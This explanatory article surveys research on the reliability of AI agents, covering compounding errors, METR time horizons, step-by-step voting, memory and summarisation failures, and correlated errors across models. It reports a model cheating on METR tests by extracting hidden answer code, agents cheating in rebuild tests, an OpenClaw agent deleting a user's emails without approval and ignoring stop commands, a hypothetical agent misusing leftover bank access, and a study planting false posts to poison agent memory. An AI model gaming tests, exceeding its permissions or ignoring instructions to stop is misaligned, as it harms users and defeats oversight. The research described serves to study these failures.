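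The actual cost would probably be higher, because a single mistake among the 300,000 checks raises the number needed to about 470,000. A system that averages one mistake in 100,000 cases would average three in 300,000 and would pass the test only one time in twenty. It would need to average only one mistake in a million cases to have about a three-in-four chance of passing.

The reviewers also have to make fewer mistakes than the system. If they wrongly reject one correct decision in a thousand, 300,000 checks will produce about 300 false reports of errors, and somebody has to examine each of those again. The checks also have to be independent, so the company needs new cases drawn at random from its actual work and can't save money by running 100 cases 3,000 times each.

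The company would also need to repeat the test for each new model, and Pan and colleagues warn that changing the instructions or tools can invalidate earlier evidence too. If it replaced its model every three months and repeated the full test each time, it would need more than 20 full-time reviewers for this testing alone.

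## How errors compound over many steps

An agent that plans a business trip makes dozens of decisions in a row, and one wrong date near the start can spoil everything that follows. The formula for compounding errors gives a probability of $p^t$ that *t* steps all succeed, if each succeeds independently with probability *p* and nothing repairs a failure. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a clean run falls to *s*:

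$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. It depends heavily on both the accuracy of a step and the success rate that the job requires:

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

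Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on an exam, but it lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short questions can make progress seem to slow when the length of the tasks that models can finish is still growing fast. As the table shows, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can take 693 steps if an even chance of success is good enough, but only about ten if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

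Real agents break the formula's assumptions, partly because they can recover from mistakes. An agent that books a hotel for the wrong night may notice when the flight confirmation arrives and change the booking. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%.

Failures also aren't spread evenly across tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, for an average of 99%. If every task takes a hundred steps, it will finish 90% of the easier ones and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. Applying the formula to the average accuracy gives only 37%, which understates how well this agent does on long tasks.

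The formula errs in the other direction if accuracy drops as the work goes on.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a drop with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiment, it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

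All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

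The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. This could have happened because the conversation grew longer or because the model's own mistakes accumulated in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history before asking for turn 100. With a history of correct answers, the models did somewhat worse than at the start, so length had some effect. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

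The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums may well continue with another wrong sum.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers suggest that training on rewards for correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to simply continue the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped.

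Other remedies helped less. When told to recheck the total on every turn, one family of models improved at first but soon ran out of room for text, and the reasoning models made mistakes in the checks. Showing a model only the last few turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. An agent planning a trip with the same restriction would forget a budget the traveller had given earlier in the conversation.

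The same study also tested how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. According to the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Gemini's to one in 540. These models are from 2025, and their successors can probably do more additions at the same accuracy.

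Keeping a running total is a harsh test, because one mistake counts as failure even if the model later corrects it. It is also a narrow test, since a calculator could do the task without error. To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic work, the researchers read notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores had causes resembling self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, so the percentages are rough.

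### Half-lives and falling failure rates

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent may do in ten actions what another does in fifty. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes of human working time, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

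In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. That length is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

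The constant rate also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts 19 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%. METR's estimate at 80% was 15 minutes, which is reasonably close given the noise in the data.

People's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than it would have with a constant failure rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have had less than a 1% chance of completing a twelve-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the group may have mixed strong and weak workers, which would slow the decline in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks.

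Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption on METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of people and machines. It adds one number, *κ*, to the half-life formula:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant. The rate rises with time if *κ* is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls if *κ* is below 1, as for an illness that is most dangerous in the first few days. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but *κ* showed no clear trend.

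This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, takes 0.6 as a typical value of *κ* for AI agents. Take two imaginary agents, both with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| | Constant rate (*κ* = 1) | Falling rate (*κ* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours |
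| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The revision therefore improves the outlook for using agents on week-long tasks when failed attempts can be discarded, but worsens it for short tasks that must be done right every time.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if no agent improves as it works. Hamilton takes the falling rate to mean roughly that agents settle into a task and improve, but the data compare short tasks with long ones rather than the early and late minutes of a single run, and some of the long tasks may be easy for an agent. So Hamilton's result doesn't contradict the running-total experiment, in which every turn was equally hard and the non-reasoning models got worse.

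METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, and the choice matters a great deal when the required success rate is high. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. For the second imaginary agent, the horizon would be half a minute under the Weibull curve and about ten minutes under METR's. Existing results don't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison of 14 language models, each curve fitted seven better. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's set has somewhat over a hundred.

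Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish any. It says that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that needs 99% success therefore can't use a 50% horizon to work out how long a job it can safely hand over, and has to test short jobs of its own.

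### How long a task agents can finish now

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months and that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model's 80% horizon as four hours.

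Cheating by models has made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same software.

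METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

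Success rates also vary a lot between tasks of the same length, which a time horizon doesn't show. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore depended partly on which tasks it was given. An employer who learns which tasks it can do can get a much higher success rate by assigning it only those, as the airline could with the steady refund agent.

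METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually score the result. Internal figures from OpenAI suggest how much this matters. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

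With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would cut a 46% success rate to 21%. The actual success rate was 35%, which fits a falling failure rate better. But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they may give agents only the long tasks that look promising. Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training and 25% of the time when writing code to run a model.

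Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's trend to the companies' current models, he gets task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark would overstate the length of tasks that agents can handle inside these companies by a factor of three or four.

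### Voting on every step

Better models alone are unlikely to be enough for a job of a million dependent steps. An agent that gets 99.99% of steps right would still make about a hundred mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead presents MAKER, a system in which a cheap model votes on every step.

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves did well with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

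MAKER makes a fresh model call for each move. The call includes only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so no history of mistakes can build up in the text. The software requests the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree on one wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

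$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With 99% accuracy, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so each extra vote of lead makes a mistake about 99 times rarer:

| Lead required | Mistakes per step | Chance of a million clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (a single call) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

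The extra accuracy takes few extra calls. A lead of *k* votes takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls on average, so a lead of four takes about 4.1 calls per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job a hundred times longer needs a lead about one vote larger.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, which got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. They required a lead of three votes before accepting a move, and MAKER made every move correctly. The formula gives about a 99.9% chance of that, but one error-free run only weakly confirms the figure, since a system that succeeds half the time could also produce one. The individual votes are better evidence, because the number of undecided moves shrank steadily after the first three rounds, much as the formula predicts.

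Voting helps only if the calls make different mistakes, and here the calls were not fully independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and those over 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled.

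Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting on the running total, but it barely helped. One likely reason is that their votes were all based on the same growing history, including any earlier mistakes, while each of MAKER's calls started with a fresh context.

### Why most office work is different

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew the strategy in advance and put it in the prompt. One line of text describes the full state of the puzzle, each position has one right move, software can check whether two answers match exactly, and no disk moves until the vote is over.

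Suppose instead that an agent has to answer a supplier who complains about a late payment. It must decide whether to check the bank records, the contract or last year's emails, and each discovery changes what it should look at next, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. If the agent writes three replies, they will differ in wording, so another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that model will make mistakes too.

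Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They distinguish carrying out a plan, which MAKER does, from having the insight to make one, and they leave open whether every important problem can be split into small enough steps. They have tried letting models do the splitting, with promising early results on an arithmetic task, multiplying large numbers.

A short program can solve the puzzle perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. They say they wanted a clean test of long execution, and the puzzle is a good one. But the simpler alternative matters more when a company is deciding what to automate. If a job breaks down into tiny steps with fixed rules and one right answer each, ordinary software can often do it for less. Voting is most useful for steps that ordinary software can't handle, such as reading the amount on a crumpled receipt before adding it to an expense claim.

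When parts of a task depend on one another, checking them against each other can do more than voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) shows mathematically when such checks can settle every part of a task. The paper notes that majority voting works for a single question with one answer and independent errors. In a proof or a program, a check can test several parts together, such as whether three pieces of code run correctly in combination. If the check passes, it clears all three. If it fails, it identifies the faulty piece only when other checks have already cleared the other two. These results assume that a check never passes faulty work. That assumption is reasonable for software that verifies formal proofs, optimistic for program tests, and much too optimistic for a model that reviews a colleague's email.

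### A service is not one long task

The half-hourly mailbox agent from the earlier cost example makes 48 runs a day, each with five model calls. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, a run succeeds 99.5% of the time. Over a 30-day month of 1,440 runs, the compounding formula gives a 0.07% chance that every run succeeds. That figure is correct but nearly useless, because one failed run doesn't make the others fail.

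METR makes the same distinction, counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because several people could share them out. In a truly long task, such as tracing a fault through a complicated program, each stage depends on what the previous ones revealed. An agent with a time horizon of two hours can therefore manage a mailbox for years if each run is short and somebody deals with the failures.

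The mailbox agent will have about seven failed runs a month, or one every four days. How much harm they do depends on how long each one goes unnoticed and unrepaired. If failures are independent, the share of the time during which at least one mistake is waiting for repair is:

| Time to notice and repair a failure | Share of time with an unrepaired mistake |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 21% |
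| 1 week | 81% |

Halving the repair time reduces the average number of outstanding mistakes as much as halving the failure rate, and it may be much easier. The agent would have to succeed in 99.93% of its runs to cut failures from seven a month to one, whereas the owner might be able to cut the repair time from a week to a day just by reading a daily list of what the agent did.

Failures that the software can detect are the easiest to handle. If a run crashes before doing anything, the software can start it again, and if failures are independent, both attempts will fail only about once in 28 months. If a run sends the wrong reply, the software treats it as a success, and repeating the run would only send another email.

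But many failures aren't independent. If the agent's login expires at eight on a Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, 120 runs fail in a row. At the average rate, that many failures would take more than a year, but one new password fixes all of them. An alarm that sounds after three consecutive failures would alert the owner by half past nine on Friday. It wouldn't catch scattered wrong replies, which the owner has to find by reading.

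The average success rate can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose only three of the 48 daily runs find a message that needs work, and all the failures happen in those three. The agent succeeds in 99.5% of all its runs, but in only 92% of the runs with work to do. An operator should measure those runs separately, and include any in which the agent wrongly ignored a message.

Repairs also take people's time. A company with a thousand such agents would have 240 failed runs a day. If each takes ten minutes to find and fix, that is 40 hours of work a day, or the work of five full-time employees. These calculations also assume that a failed run does no further damage after it ends, which is false if it leaves an incorrect note that later runs read.

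## What goes wrong when an agent carries its past with it

A failed run can keep doing damage long after it ends if it saves a false note. Suppose an agent orders the ingredients for a café. On Monday, the dairy emails that it will be closed on Friday for a public holiday. The agent shortens this to "dairy closed Fridays" and saves it. The following Wednesday, another run reads the note and orders twice the usual amount of milk for Thursday to cover the weekend. The café pours away $30 worth of sour milk. If nobody corrects the note, the café wastes the same amount every week, or about $1,500 a year.

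Only the Monday run made a mistake. The later runs reasoned correctly from their notes, so voting on each order would have changed nothing. The owner might also cut Thursday's order by hand but leave the faulty note in place. Even deleting the note may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write a weekly ordering plan. Ding and colleagues warn that deletion often removes the original entry but leaves its content in summaries and other copies.

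An agent's past can also cause trouble when a summary leaves out an instruction, a permission outlasts the job it was for, or the agent repeats or loses track of an action.

### What agents keep, and what researchers study

Ding and colleagues divide state into three layers. Object state is what the agent carries forward, such as facts, preferences, learned procedures, open tasks and the conditions that trigger later runs. The governance envelope is the information that determines whether the agent may act on an item, including where the item came from, who authorised its use, which tasks it applies to and how to undo its effects. External commitments are actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, such as ordering milk. The café's agent saved a fact without its envelope. If it had also saved the source and the date of the closure, the note would have been harmless by the following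 week.

Research has concentrated on storing and finding information. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rollback (restoring an earlier state). None of the works on rollback reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded, or what it cost. Revoking permissions also gets little attention, as only 72 works address what authorises a piece of state to influence an action.

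The researchers describe these counts as estimates from a selected set of papers. But most of their searches targeted neglected subjects such as deletion, permissions and rollback, so the selection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The gap also seems to be narrowing, as the share of works covering forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Overwriting a wrong note corrects the note but doesn't undo what was done because of it. Overwriting would have fixed the café's note if somebody had noticed the mistake, but it would not have returned the milk. Ding and colleagues accept that overwriting is enough for state that is truly disposable, and a sceptic could argue that rollback is rare because agents seldom need more than that.

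### False memories from background reading

The dairy's email was honest, but an agent that reads public websites may also pick up claims that somebody planted there. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in OpenClaw, whose heartbeat timer wakes the agent to run background checks. The version they tested, from 24 January 2026, ran these checks by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, so what the agent read in the background, usually unseen by the owner, could influence its next answer.

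The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts on it. Some recommended software versions with known security holes, and others promoted risky financial products or cited academic papers that don't exist. The posts contained only claims, not commands, and other accounts agreed with them in the comments.

Five agents read the posts, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different written personalities. When their owner asked a related question immediately afterwards, the agent described as bold gave a misleading answer 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Unanimous comments persuaded the agents more than a moderator's name on the post did. This makes defence harder, because anyone can open several accounts and have them agree with one another.

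To see whether the falsehoods would last, the researchers had the owner ask the agent to save its notes, then started a new session and asked a related question. They ran this once with the agent sent directly to the false post, and again with that post among 19 harmless ones:

| Owner's request | False post alone: saved | Influenced a later answer | One post in 20: saved | Influenced a later answer |
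|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request to save | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Explicit instruction to save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The 91% and 76% figures therefore describe something close to a worst case. In the more realistic feed, even the strongest request led to a misleading answer only 18% of the time. That percentage appears to come from 45 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 31%. Giving the agents a web search tool reduced the 76% to 42%, but some agents didn't use it, and others believed the planted claim anyway.

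The zeros in the first row are reassuring only for agents that save nothing unless asked. In some configurations, OpenClaw chooses what to save without being asked before it shortens a long conversation, and a related product called CoPaw is designed to save memories more readily. An OpenClaw update after the test removed uneventful heartbeat runs from the session's transcript, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share a session. They tested one small model, and a stronger one might be harder to fool.

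### Instructions lost in a summary

When a session approaches the limit on how much text the model can read, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on without it.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, blamed compaction when an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails in February 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue's post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction. Her screenshots show that at 6:01,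 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. she told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

The evidence for this case is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Yue wasn't certain of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed something.

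Her explanation is at least plausible, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced the same failure in an experiment, described in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to review an inbox and not to act without approval. After the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it and the agent received a scripted message to continue. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

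The missing instruction explains most of those deletions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule, and in two of the 25 in which the summary kept it. When the user restated the rule after the summary, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Having the rule in its context made the agent much safer, but it still sometimes broke the rule. The sessions used only 20 random seeds, so these rates are rough.

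In a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report 81%, based on 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and usually inserted a single instruction near the start of a long conversation about something else. Salle and colleagues examined instructions that programmers had given during their own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of a leading product experience, although it was about 75% when a different model acted as judge.

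Even 81% is less reassuring than it looks, because the summaries mainly lost prohibitions and instructions about working methods. They lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. The model can also recover some lost details about the product by rereading its files, but a request not to touch the payment code may exist only in the conversation.

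A continuous agent may write many summaries, each based on the last. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules in a test where agents rebuild an existing program: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original version. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. About 36% of the rules were left after ten summaries, compared with about 3% if every summary had lost the same share of the surviving rules as the first one did. One likely reason is that the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted half a rule on average and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7 on average.

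The agents in these runs began cheating before the first summary, so losing the rules doesn't explain why they cheated. Summarising sooner, and therefore more often, made no clear difference to the test scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A company that checks only the finished product could therefore miss the loss of the rules.

Summarising sooner may not preserve more instructions overall. Wang and colleagues found that instructions survive far better in short conversations, with about 90% retained at 10,000 tokens in one set of tests. But an agent that summarises every 10,000 tokens will do so ten times in 100,000 tokens, and each summary could lose an instruction. Calling an instruction important and repeating it makes it somewhat more likely to survive, but in tests on agents' work records, no wording got more than 38% of instructions through a summary.

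### Permissions and actions that outlive their purpose

Suppose the café's owner gives the agent access to her bank account in January so that it can gather figures for her tax return. The job takes a day, but the login stays valid. In June, while trying to settle a late bill, the agent finds that it can make payments from the account and pays the bill. None of the rules it still has on record forbids this. To prevent it, the owner has to cancel the access at the bank. Deleting a note about the tax return wouldn't be enough, because the bank accepts the login whatever is in the agent's notes.

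A permission can also grow without anyone extending it. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a user's preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation before a purchase, even though each step looks like good service. Their discussion of permissions is mostly conceptual, and they don't measure how often either problem occurs in working systems.

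Agents can also lose track of what they have done. If a summary leaves out an oat milk order that the café's agent has already placed, the next run may order it again. An idempotency key won't prevent this, because the next run treats the purchase as a new order and creates a new key. Actions can also be orphaned, meaning that they continue after the agent has lost the record of why they began. For example, the agent might arrange a monthly delivery of pumpkin syrup for the autumn menu and later clear out its notes on that menu. The syrup would then keep coming after autumn, because the agent no longer has a record linking the delivery to the menu.

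To prevent this, every outside commitment needs a link to the record that authorised it, so that closing the record also prompts the agent to deal with the commitment. Ding and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that borrows a method databases use for work with several steps. If a later step fails, the software compensates for the earlier ones, for example, by cancelling a hotel room when no flight is available. This works best when the outside service allows cancellation, which isn't possible for a sent email.

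### Claims about gradual drift

Some writers expect agents to get steadily worse the longer they run, even if no single note or summary is to blame. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026), an independent researcher, simulated 847 workflows in which teams of agents pass work to one another. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87% in stable systems and 51% in drifting ones. These figures are projections, not measurements of agents in service. They depend on Rath's assumptions, because he modelled the agents' behaviour and built the standard of correctness into the simulation. His estimate that three remedies together would reduce drift by 81.5% also depends on his assumptions.

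Real agents may still drift. The loss of rules over successive summaries is a measured but much narrower example of gradual change. Drift is hard to detect in everyday use because a company often has no correct answers to compare with the agent's work. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose calculating how strongly each message influences the next, which requires only the messages. They haven't yet tested whether a change in that number gives warning of a fault.

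### Limiting how long a mistake lasts

Expiry dates are the simplest remedy for wrong notes. The average number of wrong notes in memory equals the rate at which the agent writes them multiplied by how long they last. An agent that runs 48 times a day and writes one wrong note per thousand runs will have about 18 of them after a year if it never deletes any. If every note expires after 30 days, it will have between one and two at a time on average.

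True notes also expire, however, and a single time limit won't suit them all. A note about a holiday closure should last a week, while a customer's nut allergy should stay on file until somebody changes it. An instruction not to delete emails without approval should last until the owner withdraws it. The case for expiry is stronger for permissions, since a lapsed login usually just stalls a job and prompts a request to renew it. The disruption can still be considerable, as with the agent whose login ran out on a Friday evening.

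Recording the source of each note lets the agent check the note before acting on it. If the café's note had linked to the dairy's email, a later run could have reread the email's 500 tokens for 0.2 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price and avoided wasting $30 worth of milk. Recorded sources also help with repairs, because the owner can search for everything the agent derived from one bad email. They help less against deliberate falsehoods, because a planted post with ten approving comments will still look convincing on a second reading. Even so, the agent has more reason to doubt a claim labeled as coming from a stranger's post than one that appears without a source in its own notes.

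With rollback, the owner can restore the agent's memory to how it was before the dairy's email arrived. This also removes any copies the agent has made of the false note, but it erases every true thing the agent has learned since, including its record of the orders it has placed, so it might place them again. A more careful rollback would remove only the false note and whatever depended on it, but the software must have recorded those dependencies from the start. None of the works in the survey measured recovery, so they don't show how well either kind of rollback works.

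A fresh start discards the whole session. In the OpenClaw study, no falsehood influenced a later answer after a fresh start if the agent had saved nothing. The owner also loses whatever was useful in the session, and how much that matters depends on the job. An agent that sorts each day's invoices could probably start from the same written instructions every morning and lose little, but one that manages a client relationship could not. Memory isn't always an advantage, however. Ding and colleagues cite results in which systems designed to learn from experience eventually did worse than versions without memory.

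An agent should keep its owner's instructions even when it discards its old guesses, so instructions need separate treatment. Wang and colleagues tested a small model that reads only the user's messages, copies any standing instructions into a list and attaches the list to every summary. It captured 90% to 95% of them. In a test with two possible answers, only one of which followed the instruction, the list raised the share of answers that followed it from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. This remedy has the best experimental support of those discussed here, but it still depends on one model to recognise the instructions and another to follow them.

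Code outside the model, like the payment tool with a $50 limit, can enforce some rules even when the summary omits them. In the inbox experiment, a delete tool that required the owner's recorded approval would have prevented all the unauthorised deletions, including those in sessions where the agent still had the rule in its context. Code can also end access on a fixed date. But it can only enforce rules whose violations a program can detect, which is easy for "don't delete anything" and hard for "be tactful with this client". It also does little to prevent permitted actions based on false beliefs. The café's extra milk costs $30, which any sensible spending limit would allow.

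## When many systems make the same mistake at once

A $30 mistake becomes a different problem if a thousand cafés make it on the same morning. Suppose each of a dairy's 1,000 customers leaves its ordering to an agent, and each agent orders twice the usual amount of milk on 1% of days. The agents might make this mistake independently, or they might all run on one model and misread the same emails in the same way:

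| | Independent agents | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders in a year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Average per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days with no wrong orders | practically none | about 361 |
| Wrong orders on the worst day | about 20 | 1,000 |

Errors are correlated when several systems tend to make them on the same cases. You can't see this from the average or from any one café's experience, because each café has three or four bad days a year whether or not the errors are correlated. The dairy does notice, because it can find milk for 20 extra orders but not for 1,000.

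Correlation can help, because a thousand identical failures are easier to spot than ten scattered ones, and one correction may fix them all, as a new password did for the mailbox agent. Correlation does the most damage where losses grow faster than the number of failures, or where people rely on one system to make up for another's mistakes.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Copies of one model will make similar mistakes, and different models often do too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349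 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Buying from different companies helped only a little. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rose by more than 13 points. This may be partly because accurate models no longer make obvious mistakes and choose only the most plausible wrong answers. An incorrect answer key would also make accurate models appear to fail together.

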